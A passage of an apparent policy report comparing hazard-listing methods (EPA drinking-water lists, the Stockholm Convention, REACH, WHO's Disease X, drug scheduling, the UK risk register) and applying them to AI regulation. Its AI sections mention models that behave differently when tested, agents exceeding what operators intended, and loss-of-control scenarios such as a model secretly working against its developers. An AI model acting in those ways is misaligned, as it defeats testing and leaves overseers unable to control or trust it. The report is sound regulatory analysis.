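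GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the cap of 30 contaminants stopped the EPA from collecting data on others that suppliers could have tested for at little extra cost. A shortage of test methods also limits what the EPA can monitor. The EPA put microplastics on its draft sixth list, although nobody yet knows which sizes and types of particle are harmful and there is no validated way to measure them in drinking water. *EPA punts on microplastics in tap water monitoring rule* (Willson, 2026) reports that two months later the agency left them out of the next monitoring round, although several states had asked it to include them. Suppliers will instead test for 30 other contaminants between 2028 and 2030, according to *EPA Declines to Add Microplastics to Proposed UCMR 6* (Jenner & Block, 2026). At the programme's usual pace, the following round would run from 2033 to 2035.

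Listing microplastics was still reasonable. IARC's advisers had passed over them for lack of studies, but the EPA listed them largely to prompt those studies. A gap in the evidence can be a reason to add a substance to a watch tier.

Few candidates have gone any further. The EPA has made final decisions on 42 contaminants since 1996, counting nine in March 2026 (EPA (2026)).

| Year of final decision | Contaminants to regulate | Contaminants not to regulate |
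|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0 | 9 |
| 2008 | 0 | 11 |
| 2011 | 1 (perchlorate) | 0 |
| 2016 | 0 | 4 |
| 2021 | 2 (PFOA and a relative, PFOS) | 6 |
| 2026 | 0 | 9 |

*Report on the Chemical Regulation Process Under the Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026), by PEER, a campaign group for public employees, counts 209 chemicals and chemical groups that have appeared on at least one of the six lists. Two of them, PFOA and PFOS, now have enforceable limits. Roughly four-fifths have never had a final decision.

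The process can be working even if it leads to few regulations, because a broad list of candidates should include many harmless contaminants, and a reasoned decision not to regulate is useful to a water supplier. The EPA's choice of which contaminants to decide on is worrying. GAO concluded in 2011 that the availability of data, rather than concern for public health, had driven the selections in 2003 and 2008. The EPA based 16 of its 20 decisions not to regulate up to then on a finding that hardly anyone was exposed. *Safe Drinking Water Act*, GAO's testimony from the same year, quotes an EPA official who called these decisions the "low hanging fruit".

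The duty to decide on five contaminants encourages EPA to choose ones it can easily decline to regulate, because an easy refusal counts towards the five just as much as a hard case. EPA (2011) replied that it could not make a credible decision without enough evidence, and that it had identified 32 contaminants with enough data and would choose among them by health concern. That is an improvement, but a dangerous contaminant with poor data would still have to wait for somebody to study it.

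### Twenty-nine years of perchlorate

Perchlorate is an ingredient of rocket fuel and fireworks that can stop the thyroid gland from taking up iodine. In pregnant women, the resulting change in hormone levels may harm the child's developing brain. The EPA put perchlorate on its first list in 1998. In October 2008 it proposed not to regulate it, because very few water systems had enough to cause harm. It then considered infants and young children as well as pregnant women, lowered the concentration it considered a concern, and in February 2011 decided to regulate perchlorate.

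The Act's deadlines required a limit by May 2015. But the agency's scientific advisers asked for a better model, one that would predict harm to children and not just a change in iodine uptake. Building it and putting it through two rounds of outside review took years, according to EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulation for Perchlorate* (2026). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued in 2016 over the missed deadlines. According to EPA's *Perchlorate in Drinking Water*, the agency proposed a limit of 56 micrograms per litre in June 2019, asked in the same proposal whether it should drop the idea, and did so in July 2020.

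A federal appeals court reversed that withdrawal in May 2023. The court held that once the EPA has made a final decision to regulate, it must issue the regulation, even if later evidence weighs against doing so. So in January 2026 the agency proposed limits of 20, 40 or 80 micrograms per litre, though it said the benefits would not justify the costs. It must sign the final rule by 21 May 2027.

Some of the delay produced better science, and some water suppliers cut their perchlorate levels without a federal limit. But people whose water contained too much had no national protection for nearly three decades, whichever of the EPA's views was right.

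The ruling also means that the EPA cannot withdraw a decision to regulate a chemical, though it can revisit a refusal in any later cycle. PEER notes that the agency declined to regulate 2,6-dinitrotoluene in 2008 and has put it on the 2026 draft list. An official who is unsure now has a good reason to refuse or wait. Strontium received a preliminary decision to regulate in 2014 and still has no final one.

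*Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)* (Humphreys, 2024) describes a long-running argument in Washington between people who think the process is too slow and people who fear that removing steps would raise water bills without improving health. Both sides can cite perchlorate. The EPA took about 13 years to decide to regulate it, and later said the evidence behind that decision did not hold up.

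### The Stockholm Convention

Under the Stockholm Convention, governments agree to ban or restrict pollutants that last for years and travel across borders. Any member government can nominate a chemical. A committee of 31 government-appointed experts meets about once a year and reviews each nomination in three stages, which the treaty sets out in separate annexes.

Annex D is the screening stage, and it contains actual numbers:

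- **Persistence.** Half of the chemical is still there after two months in water, or after six months in soil or sediment.
- **Accumulation in living things.** The concentration in fish or other aquatic animals is more than 5,000 times that in the water around them. If nobody has measured this, a laboratory test of how readily the chemical moves from water into a fat-like solvent can stand in.
- **Long-range travel.** Scientists have found it far from any source, or its properties suggest that it can get there. For a chemical that travels by air, half must remain after two days.
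- **Harm.** There is evidence of damage to health or the environment, or toxicity data that suggest it.

A chemical can miss a numerical threshold and still pass on other evidence, because the treaty requires the committee to apply the criteria flexibly. PFOA fell far below the bioaccumulation threshold of 5,000 because it dissolves in water and fish excrete it quickly. But it passed on the evidence that it stays in human blood for years and builds up in air-breathing mammals. A strict reading of the threshold, which was designed around fish, would have kept PFOA off the list.

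At the Annex E stage, the committee writes a risk profile, which covers where the chemical comes from, how much of it people and wildlife are exposed to, and what it does to them. It then decides whether the chemical is likely to cause significant harm far from its source, such that "global action is warranted". It waits until the next stage, Annex F, to consider what controls would cost, what substitutes exist and who would lose out. The committee then makes a recommendation to the member governments, who decide at their meeting every two years.

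The European Union nominated PFOA in 2015, and in October of that year the committee agreed that the chemical met the screening criteria. The committee adopted the risk profile in September 2016 and the evaluation of controls in October 2017. It spent another year considering requests for exemptions before recommending a ban. In May 2019 governments added PFOA to the list of chemicals to eliminate, with time-limited exemptions for uses such as some firefighting foams and medical implants. The ban took effect for most countries in December 2020. Since the committee meets once a year and each stage normally needs a meeting, four years from nomination to decision is close to the fastest possible.

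The treaty has a clause for cases where the science is incomplete. If the committee finds global action warranted on the basis of the risk profile, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding". The committee must still consider serious harm likely, but it doesn't have to wait for proof.

The clause that applied to PFOA doesn't make the experts agree on what is likely. It also applied to short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a family of industrial chemicals used in metalworking and plastics, which the European Union nominated in 2006. They passed the screening the same year, but the committee argued over the risk profile until 2015, and governments listed them only in 2017.

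By 2025 governments had added 25 entries to the treaty's original twelve. Most chemicals that governments nominate are eventually added to the treaty, whereas hardly any on the American candidate list eventually get a limit. A government has to assemble a case before it nominates a chemical, so national ministries do much of the sorting before the public procedure begins. The treaty's higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its committee is more willing to act.

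### The EU's Candidate List

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, first checks whether a substance falls into a defined category. A substance qualifies as "of very high concern" if it causes cancer, genetic mutations or harm to reproduction, or if it is persistent, accumulates in living things and is toxic. A substance that is extremely persistent and accumulates very strongly qualifies even without proof of toxicity.

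An EU country, or the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) at the Commission's request, writes a dossier arguing that a substance belongs in one of these categories. ECHA publishes the dossier and invites comments for 45 days. If anybody raises a relevant objection, the dossier goes to a committee of national representatives, who must agree unanimously. If they don't, the Commission decides. ECHA normally updates the list twice a year, so a substance can go from dossier to listing in about five months. The list began with 15 entries in 2008 and had about 250 by the end of 2025. ECHA added PFOA in June 2013, six years before the Stockholm ban.

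Regulators can list a substance quickly, partly because the dossier usually relies on work that other bodies have finished. For instance, EU scientists may already have spent years classifying the substance as a cause of cancer. Listing is also quicker because the immediate duties are modest. A company that sells a product containing more than 0.1 percent of a listed substance must tell its business customers and any consumers who ask. Stricter duties apply if the Commission later moves the substance to the Authorisation List, where its use is forbidden after a set date unless a company gets permission. That list had 59 entries by 2022. The Candidate List is therefore a watch list that also affects what companies use, because many manufacturers would rather drop a substance than tell customers about it.

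Because lawmakers knew that their categories would not cover everything, REACH also allows case-by-case listing where there is "scientific evidence of probable serious effects" that raise an "equivalent level of concern". At first officials used this route mainly for chemicals that disrupt hormones, but they have also used it for chemicals that cause severe breathing allergies. The proposer has to show that the harm is comparable to the named ones, for example in how serious or irreversible it is, or in how hard it is to set a safe level. Making this case takes longer than matching a chemical to a category, but it lets officials list chemicals for harms nobody had thought of in 2006 without waiting for new legislation.

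### Close relatives

When chemical companies stopped using PFOA, some switched to GenX, another PFAS with a shorter molecule. GenX leaves the body faster, so it doesn't meet the EU's test for accumulation. But it hardly breaks down, moves easily through water and is hard for treatment plants to remove. In 2019 the Netherlands proposed listing it through the "equivalent concern" route, and ECHA listed it that July.

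Regulators who list one chemical at a time can stay years behind manufacturers who switch to close relatives. ECHA listed bisphenol A, a hormone-disrupting chemical in plastics and till receipts, in January 2017. Paper makers replaced much of it with bisphenol S, which turned out to have similar effects, and ECHA listed bisphenol S in January 2023.

The obvious remedy is to list the whole family of chemicals. The Stockholm Convention's entry for PFOA also covers its salts and any compound that can break down into it. The EPA went further by including all PFAS that match a structural definition on its fifth candidate list, except the two it was about to regulate. More than 4,000 PFAS were on record, and there was hardly any data on most of them, so the EPA could not have assessed each one separately.

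Regulating chemicals as a group requires a definition of the group, and people will disagree about what it should include. The EPA's draft definition of PFAS described a single chemical structure. Commenters noted that it excluded a PFAS that scientists had found in North Carolina's Cape Fear River, a source of drinking water. The agency widened the definition to three structures and conceded that manufacturers might still produce fluorinated chemicals that fall outside it.

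Listing chemicals as a group also lets in members with little evidence against them. One commenter asked why the EPA had listed 23 of the hundreds of by-products of water disinfection as a group when the evidence about them varied so much. The two scientific teams had not reviewed those by-products because another part of the agency was already looking at them. Fifteen members of the new pharmaceuticals group on the sixth list reached the pool through the screening, but the EPA also cites more than a decade of public concern as a reason for listing the group.

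None of this matters much on a watch tier. Before the EPA can impose duties, it has to apply its three legal tests to the group, or to the part it wants to regulate. In 2024 it set limits for PFOA, GenX and several other relatives of PFOA. EPA's *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026) proposed to cancel the decisions for four of these chemicals, including GenX, although the perchlorate ruling seems to stand in the way. The agency is keeping the limits for PFOA and PFOS, but EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) would give water suppliers longer to meet them.

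### What the stages cost

| | US drinking water | Stockholm Convention | EU Candidate List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start | EPA staff, or anyone by nomination | Any member government | An EU country, or ECHA at the Commission's request |
| First gate | A score for toxicity and occurrence | Persistence, accumulation, travel and harm | A named type of hazard, or equivalent concern |
| What listing leads to | Study, and perhaps monitoring | Ban or restriction | Duty to inform customers, perhaps a later ban |
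| PFOA | Listed 2009, decision 2021, limit 2024 | Nominated 2015, listed 2019 | Listed 2013 |

Each extra gate saves expert time and gives the public another set of reasons it can check, but it also adds a chance of dropping a harmful candidate. If each of three gates passes 90 percent of the harmful candidates that reach it, only about 73 percent get through all three. A regulator can reduce that loss by making the early gates lenient, because a false alarm at that stage does little harm. The Stockholm procedure roughly follows this pattern, with flexible screening first and a stricter test of likely harm later.

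Years lost to delay are harder to recover. PFOA spent 12 years on the American watch tier before the EPA decided to regulate it, and people drank it throughout that time. A watch tier reduces the harm from delay only if listing an item leads to some action. The European tier makes companies disclose what they sell, and the American one can at least lead to measurements. If a list only recorded official concern, a regulator could leave awkward candidates on it indefinitely.

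### The same gates for AI models

Regulators of frontier AI already have a list of candidate risks in the MIT repository. To screen it as the EPA does, they would score each risk on what models can do and on how many people could use that ability or be harmed by it.

The largest gap is at the next stage. The EU's Code has nothing like the EPA's monitoring programme between its four risks with full duties and the long set of examples that each company considers by itself. The AI Office could choose a few unlisted risks every year and ask every provider to run the same test on each. For mental health, the test might be a standard set of simulated conversations with a distressed user. A provider wouldn't have to accept that the risk is systemic, just as a water supplier doesn't have to accept that lithium is harmful. The office would get comparable results instead of the separate judgements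 it gets today from companies with an interest in the answer.

The Stockholm stages suggest a further change, which is to judge how severe a risk is before asking whether companies can assess it. The treaty's committee decides whether a chemical is dangerous enough for global action before it considers which controls are practical. The Code's drafters mixed the two questions in December 2024, when they allowed a risk to be listed only if companies could assess it. Under the Stockholm order, a severe risk without a good test would pass the danger stage, and everyone could then see that the missing test was holding it up.

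Listing by group is easier for AI than for chemicals because the Code's entries name harms rather than particular models. A company can't escape the entry for cyber offence by releasing a successor under a new name. The definition of which models count is easier to get around. A developer could train a model with slightly fewer operations than the legal threshold, or get a dangerous result by combining several smaller models and tools, none of which qualifies alone.

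The comparison is limited because evidence about AI models goes out of date faster than evidence about chemicals. PFOA is the same molecule it was in 1998, so a careful measurement of how long it stays in the blood will still be correct in thirty years. A test of an AI model describes one version with one set of tools and safeguards, and the next release can make it obsolete. Some models also seem to behave differently when they detect a test, which chemicals cannot do. If the AI Office copied the EPA's timetable, it would list a risk this year, collect data two to four years later, and base its decision on models that few people still used.

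The ways people could be harmed change more slowly than the models do. A regulator could therefore update the list of named risks fairly slowly, giving full reasons at each stage, and revise the tests and danger thresholds every few months. Even a legally binding entry on the EU's chemicals list can take about five months if someone has assembled the evidence beforehand. When that is still too slow, drug regulators can list a new substance temporarily and finish the assessment afterwards.

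## How do listing bodies deal with hazards that are new or unknown?

The EPA can score 25,000 chemicals because each one already has a name and a database entry. A hazard that nobody has thought of can't enter such a procedure. Officials may also name a hazard but describe it wrongly, and so prepare for the wrong one. Or they may identify a hazard correctly, such as a drug that reached the streets last month, but lack the studies to prove that it is harmful. The World Health Organization, the British government and drug regulators have developed methods for these problems, and later events show how well those methods worked.

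### WHO's place for an unknown disease

In May 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, WHO's member states asked it for a plan to speed up research on dangerous diseases. The resulting "R&D Blueprint" lists priority diseases that could cause a public health emergency and lack adequate vaccines or treatments. In a notice reproduced by PreventionWeb, a UN website on disasters, WHO warned that the list did not indicate "the most likely causes of the next epidemic". WHO left influenza off, for example, because other programmes already covered it.

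A panel drew up WHO's first list of priority diseases in December 2015 as a stopgap, and WHO then built a formal method for revising it, described in its *2018 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* (2018). WHO asked more than 90 experts to propose two diseases each, which produced a list of 20. The same experts each picked up to five of the 20, and the six most popular joined the nine diseases already on the 2017 list. At a two-day meeting in Geneva, participants then removed four of the 15 as outside the list's scope, including cholera, which already had a major control programme.

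Participants compared the remaining eleven diseases on 29 factors, grouped under seven criteria such as how easily a disease passes between people. Each criterion has a weight, and a disease's total is the sum of its scores multiplied by the weights:

total = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₇*s*₇

When WHO checked an earlier round of scoring, it found that the availability of vaccines and treatments had hardly affected the ranking, even though this criterion was heavily weighted. This was probably because nearly all the candidate diseases lacked vaccines and treatments, so they scored about the same.

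The participants decided that the totals were not good enough to rank the diseases directly, so they used them only to pick the four lowest scorers for further debate. They quickly agreed to keep Rift Valley fever but could not agree on the other three, which they put in a group to be "watched carefully" and reconsidered the next year.

The final list had seven named entries and an eighth called "Disease X". According to a WHO statement in Healio's *WHO prioritizes 'Disease X' in R&D blueprint* (2018), the name stands for the knowledge that a pathogen not yet known to infect people could cause a serious international epidemic. Participants scored eleven diseases, but Disease X was not one of them. Nobody can estimate how easily an unknown germ spreads. The entry encourages research that would be useful whatever the germ turned out to be, such as work on vaccine methods that scientists can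 adapt quickly.

The previous year's list also allowed for new diseases. It covered nine diseases plus any that WHO identified with its "decision instrument for new diseases", according to WHO's *2017 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the R&D Blueprint* (2017). That instrument could help only after a new disease had appeared, whereas Disease X gave researchers a reason to prepare beforehand.

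### Zika, Ebola, COVID-19 and mpox

WHO has declared international emergencies over four diseases since it published the first list, and readers can check whether each disease was on the version in force at the time.

| Disease and date of emergency | Position on WHO's latest list at the time |
|---|---|
| Zika, February 2016 | Second tier, below the main priorities |
| Ebola, July 2019 | On the main list |
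| COVID-19, January 2020 | Not named; SARS and MERS on the main list, other dangerous coronaviruses in the "watched carefully" group |
| Mpox, July 2022 | Neither on the main list nor in the "watched carefully" group |

The 2015 panel was right to include Zika, but the virus was already spreading in Brazil. The emergency came less than two months later, too soon for the listing to lead to a vaccine. Ebola was an easier choice because it had recently caused the epidemic in West Africa.

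The 2017 list had an entry for "other highly pathogenic coronaviral diseases", which would have covered COVID-19. In February 2018 the participants decided to name specific diseases rather than families. They combined SARS and MERS into one entry and moved the other coronaviruses to the group to be watched. The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared less than two years later. The participants had narrowed the list even though they noted at the same meeting the value of developing treatments and vaccines for whole families of pathogens.

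It is hard to tell how much this change mattered. Although SARS and MERS had been on the list since 2015, there was no human vaccine for any coronavirus before the pandemic, as the virologist Malik Peiris points out in Scientific American's *These Pathogens Could Spark the Next Pandemic, Scientists Warn*. But earlier research on MERS, a known relative of the new virus, did help scientists design the first COVID-19 vaccines.

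A better test of the Disease X entry than whether it predicted COVID-19 is whether it led people to do useful work that they would not have done otherwise. It had existed for less than two years when the pandemic began, which left little time for such work. COVID-19 is sometimes described as the first Disease X, but any new disease would have fitted the entry, so the match does not show that it was a good forecast.

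Leaving out mpox, then called monkeypox, was a different kind of failure, because scientists had known about the virus for decades. WHO collected its experts' proposals between August and December 2017, while Nigeria was dealing with its first outbreak in almost 40 years, yet monkeypox was not among the 20 diseases on the resulting list. Participants at the February meeting stressed its danger and called for better surveillance, better tests and a rapid evaluation of existing medical tools, but they did not add it to the list. Disease X could not make up for the omission, because it covers unknown pathogens and monkeypox was known but neglected.

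### From single diseases to families

WHO changed its approach in 2024 with *Pathogens prioritization*, for which more than 200 scientists from over 50 countries evaluated 1,652 pathogens in 28 families of viruses and one core group of bacteria. Each family had its own expert group, which first decided whether any member of the family could cause an international emergency. The group then proposed "prototype pathogens", members that researchers could study as models for the rest of the family. A separate committee compared the families.

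Scientists study a prototype because what they learn should apply to other members of its family, including undiscovered ones. The prototype need not be the most dangerous member. Peiris notes that many antiviral drugs work across a group of viruses. WHO recommends research on every family, and separates developing medical tools against known threats from developing them for prototypes.

The family approach would have dealt with COVID-19 better than the 2018 list did, because the virus was new but belonged to a known family. It also makes Disease X less vague, since a funder can pay for a vaccine against a prototype pathogen but can't test one against an unknown disease. But a pathogen from an unfamiliar family would still come as a surprise, and a vaccine for one virus doesn't always work on its relatives. The new list also names more than 30 priority pathogens, including mpox and influenza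 A, so it gives a funder with a small budget less guidance than the eight entries on the 2018 list did.

### Listing a drug before the evidence is in

Drug regulators usually have a laboratory sample of a new drug but lack time to study it. Chemists slightly alter the molecule of a banned drug, sell the result legally, and move on to another version when governments ban that one too. The EU calls these products "new psychoactive substances".

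EUDA's *The EU Early Warning System on new psychoactive substances (NPS)* describes the European response. The EU set up the system in 1997, strengthened it in 2005 and brought in faster rules in November 2018. The EU's drugs agency, now called EUDA, runs it in close cooperation with the police agency Europol. Under the 2018 rules, a substance can pass through four stages:

1. A country reports a signal, such as a seizure, a poisoning or a sample that its laboratories don't recognise.
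2. If the reports are worrying enough, the agency asks countries for more information and has five weeks to write an initial report.
3. The European Commission has two weeks to decide whether to request a full risk assessment, which the agency must then finish within six weeks.
4. The Commission can ban the substance across the EU, and member states have six months to change their own laws.

The initial report is only meant to help the Commission choose the next step. For example, EUDA recently prepared a report on the stimulant N-ethylnorpentedrone, citing potential public health risks, and left the full assessment for later. The agency can also assess several structurally similar substances together, according to *New legislation, bringing faster response to new drugs, applies from today* (2018), which it published under its former name, EMCDDA.

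Countries reported 51 substances for the first time in 2017, and by the end of 2024 the agency was monitoring more than 1,000. Only a small share reach a full risk assessment. The rest stay on what is effectively a watch tier, where laboratories and hospitals know what to look for and can raise the alarm if people start dying.

The newer rules sped up bans. Countries first reported mephedrone, a stimulant, in 2008, and EU governments agreed to ban it in December 2010. Countries first reported isotonitazene, a powerful opioid, in the summer of 2019, and the Commission banned it in September 2020. Member states had until June 2021 to put that ban into national law. Even under the newer rules, almost two years could pass before every country had to act, and the scientific assessment took less than half of that time.

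The United States can act much faster because it can impose controls before the scientific evaluation is finished. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can place a substance in Schedule I, the strictest legal category, for two years if this is necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". It must give 30 days' notice but doesn't have to wait for the health department's scientific and medical evaluation, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary scheduling*. The DEA can extend the listing by a year if it has started the process of listing the substance permanently.

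On 15 December 2025, the US Drug Enforcement Administration gave notice that it would temporarily list bromazolam, a sedative related to Valium (DEA, 2025). It could issue the order from 14 January 2026, and later did. A temporary listing carries the same criminal penalties as a permanent one, so people can go to prison, or research can be delayed, over a substance that turns out to be harmless or even useful. The two-year limit on temporary listings is meant to contain that harm.

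The limit did not work as intended for fentanyl, the opioid behind most American overdose deaths in recent years. The DEA announced that it would temporarily list every fentanyl-related substance that was not already on a schedule (DEA, 2017). A substance belongs to this class if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of five types of chemical modification (DEA, 2024). The class therefore includes molecules that nobody has made yet, so chemists cannot escape the law by slightly changing a molecule.

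The order took effect in February 2018 and was due to expire two years later. Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025. In late 2024, the DEA was still issuing a rule on seven individual members of the class. An expiry date makes officials gather evidence only if they can finish the work in time and politicians are willing to let the listing lapse. Here the class was too large for officials to finish in time, and the drug was too deadly for politicians to let the listing lapse. Two or three years is more realistic for a single substance such as bromazolam.

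### The pandemic on Britain's register

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024) found that British officials had ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk since 2005, long before COVID-19. The ranking comes from the government's classified assessment of national emergencies, and the government has published a version of this assessment, the National Risk Register, since 2008. A briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, estimated that a flu pandemic had a 3 percent chance of occurring each year and that a bad one would kill 750,000 people.

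That figure came from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. Planners use these scenarios to work out what they might need, such as hospital beds or vaccines. Officials used two for infectious disease.

| Year of assessment | Deaths assumed in an influenza pandemic | Deaths assumed from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
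| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The Department of Health and Social Care based the UK's 2019 scenario for a new disease other than flu solely on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003. Expert advisers had called an outbreak of that kind "likely" but said they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. By relying on SARS alone, planners treated a danger of unknown size as a small one. More than 200,000 people in the UK later died with COVID-19, about a thousand times the number of deaths in the scenario.

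The two scenarios also led to different kinds of planning, but neither gave anyone a reason to plan contact tracing for millions of people. In the influenza scenario, half the population fell ill and officials assumed that nothing would slow the spread. In the 2019 scenario for other diseases, basic contact tracing contained the outbreak after about 2,000 people had fallen ill. According to the assessments, the health department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan but never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

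Officials also paid too little attention to the harm that a pandemic response could cause. A government board later noted that the economy had shrunk by a quarter between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown, and called the lack of a full risk assessment for such measures a significant gap.

The Inquiry rejected some witnesses' claim that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, because SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. Katharine Hammond, who from 2016 to 2020 ran the office that produced the assessments, argued more convincingly that it was not reasonable to plan for everything and that her office lacked the staff to write several scenarios for each risk. She was right that planning time is limited, but one more pandemic scenario would have exposed the gap. It needed to cover a new respiratory virus that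 spread as widely as flu but might still be contained.

The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland largely copied the British method, including its flaws. Scotland's version replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones.

The Inquiry recommended moving away from single worst-case scenarios. It also agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method in 2021, that governments should give likelihood less weight when setting priorities. This advice makes sense for emergency planning, where most preparations are useful in several emergencies. It is less suited to a list that imposes duties, where likelihood helps keep the list short.

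### The British method since the Inquiry

UK officials introduced more general pandemic scenarios in 2022. Further changes include more frequent updates, groups of outside experts who challenge the assumptions, and a pilot with the Academy to assess whether the country could respond to a broader range of scenarios (UK government, 2025). The pandemic scenario now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

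In the latest register, published in July 2026, officials use WHO's name for an unknown pathogen, "disease X". The Cabinet Office's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a disease X pandemic a catastrophic impact and a 5 to 25 percent chance of happening within five years. The old estimate of 3 percent a year works out at about 14 percent over five years, well inside that range, so officials have changed the description of the danger but kept roughly the same estimate.

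The main pandemic scenario still has half the population falling ill, as the earlier influenza scenario did, though the guide warns that the real share could be higher or lower. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, criticised the general pandemic scenario in an earlier edition for relying too heavily on past events. It wanted officials to consider what is possible as well as what has already happened.

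AI first appeared in the National Risk Register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor. The register now covers 95 risks, but the government assesses most of AI's dangers separately, as one of 26 "chronic" risks. The guide defines these as continuous challenges, such as climate change, that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. "Acute" risks are sudden events that need an emergency response. Officials must consider how AI could make acute risks worse, and the July update added cyber-attacks on water systems, data infrastructure and the police, partly because of AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026).

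This works for AI that helps a human attacker, but less well for an AI system that evades human control. In February 2026, the minister Jarvis was asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the technology department's separate AI risk register already included them. None of the additions the Cabinet Office described in July was a loss-of-control event.

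Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that over the same summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's own AI Security Institute reported incidents in which AI agents went well beyond what their operators had intended. By October the government was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. Such an incident would be an acute risk by the government's own definition. The classified assessment may include a suitable scenario, but local planners and businesses who rely on the public guide will find AI described mainly as a slow problem. Planners made a similar mistake before 2020, when they listed a new disease but assumed the outbreak would stay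 small.

### Choosing a method for an AI risk

The EU's Code relies on each company's open-ended search to find AI dangers that nobody has named. A company can find only what its own staff think of, and it has little reason to pay for research that would mostly help others. As with Disease X, governments could also fund work that would be useful in almost any AI emergency. Britain's October plans include some of this, such as working out how to respond to incidents with AI agents and how to identify and report near misses. Regulators could also follow WHO's use of pathogen families by grouping risks by how the harm happens and studying one well-understood example from each group, though lessons may carry over less reliably between AI failures than between related viruses.

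The regulator needs several scenarios for an entry that is already on the list but may be badly described. "Loss of control" could mean a model that secretly works against its developers, an agent that breaks rules to finish a routine job, or thousands of copies that make the same mistake at once. A company that tests only for the first could pass every test and still cause the second. The regulator should also state which safeguards it assumes are working in each scenario. British planners assumed that contact tracing would work in one scenario and left it out of the other, so they never asked what would happen if it was needed but overwhelmed.

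Regulators could provisionally list a danger that experts can describe but not yet prove. Automated AI research, which the Code's drafters moved into a broader entry in 2024, might qualify. If the AI Office ordered common tests of unlisted risks, as the EPA does for contaminants in water, it could include automated research for a year or two. The duty to test would then end unless the office published a case for keeping it. The office could perhaps add such an entry through the emergency updates that some have proposed for the Code, and providers' forecasts could help it choose which danger to test first. A duty to run tests would be far less harsh than a Schedule I listing, so the office could act on weaker evidence than the DEA needs. But it would have to decide at the start who will analyse the results and by when, and keep the entry narrow enough for them to finish.

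## Have lists followed harm, or attention?

Nobody can yet compare the AI lists with the harm that followed, because the worst harms on them have not happened. Researchers have made that comparison for endangered animals, polluted land, drugs and software flaws. In each case they compared an official list, or the money and effort that went with it, with a separate estimate of the danger.

### Eagles and grizzly bears

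The US Congress wanted officials to decide which species to protect solely on "the best available scientific information", according to the economics magazine *Choices*. Metrick and Weitzman (1996), in *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, tested whether the government did this. They looked for features of American vertebrates that predicted whether the government protected a species and how much it spent on that species. Some features were scientific, such as how close the species was to extinction and whether it had close living relatives. They called others "visceral", such as the animal's size and whether people think of it as a higher form of life.

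The visceral features mattered much more. Among protected species, those in greater danger even tended to receive less money. An earlier version of the study, *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation* (1994), names the bald eagle, the Florida scrub jay and the grizzly bear as animals that got a lot of attention despite being in relatively little danger.

The main weakness is that size can affect spending for reasons unrelated to charm. A grizzly bear needs far more land than a salamander, so saving it costs more. Past spending can also make a species look safe. If an eagle has recovered after twenty years of protection, the data will show a lot of money going to a bird in little danger, even though cutting the money might endanger it again. The spending result is also less damning than the same result for listing would be, because the law's requirement to use science applies to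 the decision to list.

### The EPA ranks its own work

In 1987 the EPA published *Unfinished Business*, a study of whether the agency was working on the largest environmental problems. Richard Morgenstern, who ran the office that published it, describes the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987). About 75 managers and experts divided the agency's field into 31 problems and, over about nine months, ranked them separately by four kinds of risk: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damaged materials. Morgenstern then compared the rankings with the agency's effort and with national opinion polls.

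| Problem | Experts' view of the remaining risk | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Accidental chemical releases | High | Low | High |

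Morgenstern concluded that, overall, the EPA's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the estimated risks. The last row of the table is an exception, because the public and the experts both worried about chemical accidents but the EPA did little about them. The law explains part of the mismatch between priorities and risks. GAO pointed out that the EPA worked under about a dozen statutes, each with its own standards, so it had little freedom to move effort from one problem to another.

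The rankings were expert opinion based on thin data, not a count of deaths. For toxic air pollution, the staff had reasonable figures on about 30 chemicals out of hundreds or thousands. They had to guess whether those 30 were the most harmful or only a small part of a much larger problem. Experts can also be wrong in ways that take decades to show, and few would now rank global warming as a low health risk.

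The staff also ranked the risk that remained under existing controls. Industrial water pollution looked small partly because the EPA had spent years reducing it, so its low rank was no reason to cut the programme. Morgenstern thought this explanation did not apply to hazardous waste, where the risk looked low even though the agency had no long history of working to reduce it. But the staff had not estimated how much spending could reduce any of the risks, so he could say only that he strongly suspected the agency should shift its effort.

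The EPA's outside scientific advisers reviewed the study in *Reducing Risk* (1990). William Reilly, then head of the agency, used their report to open a national debate on whether Congress and the EPA should set priorities by comparing risks, and whether the science was good enough for that (EPA Journal, 1991).

### Cleaning up waste sites

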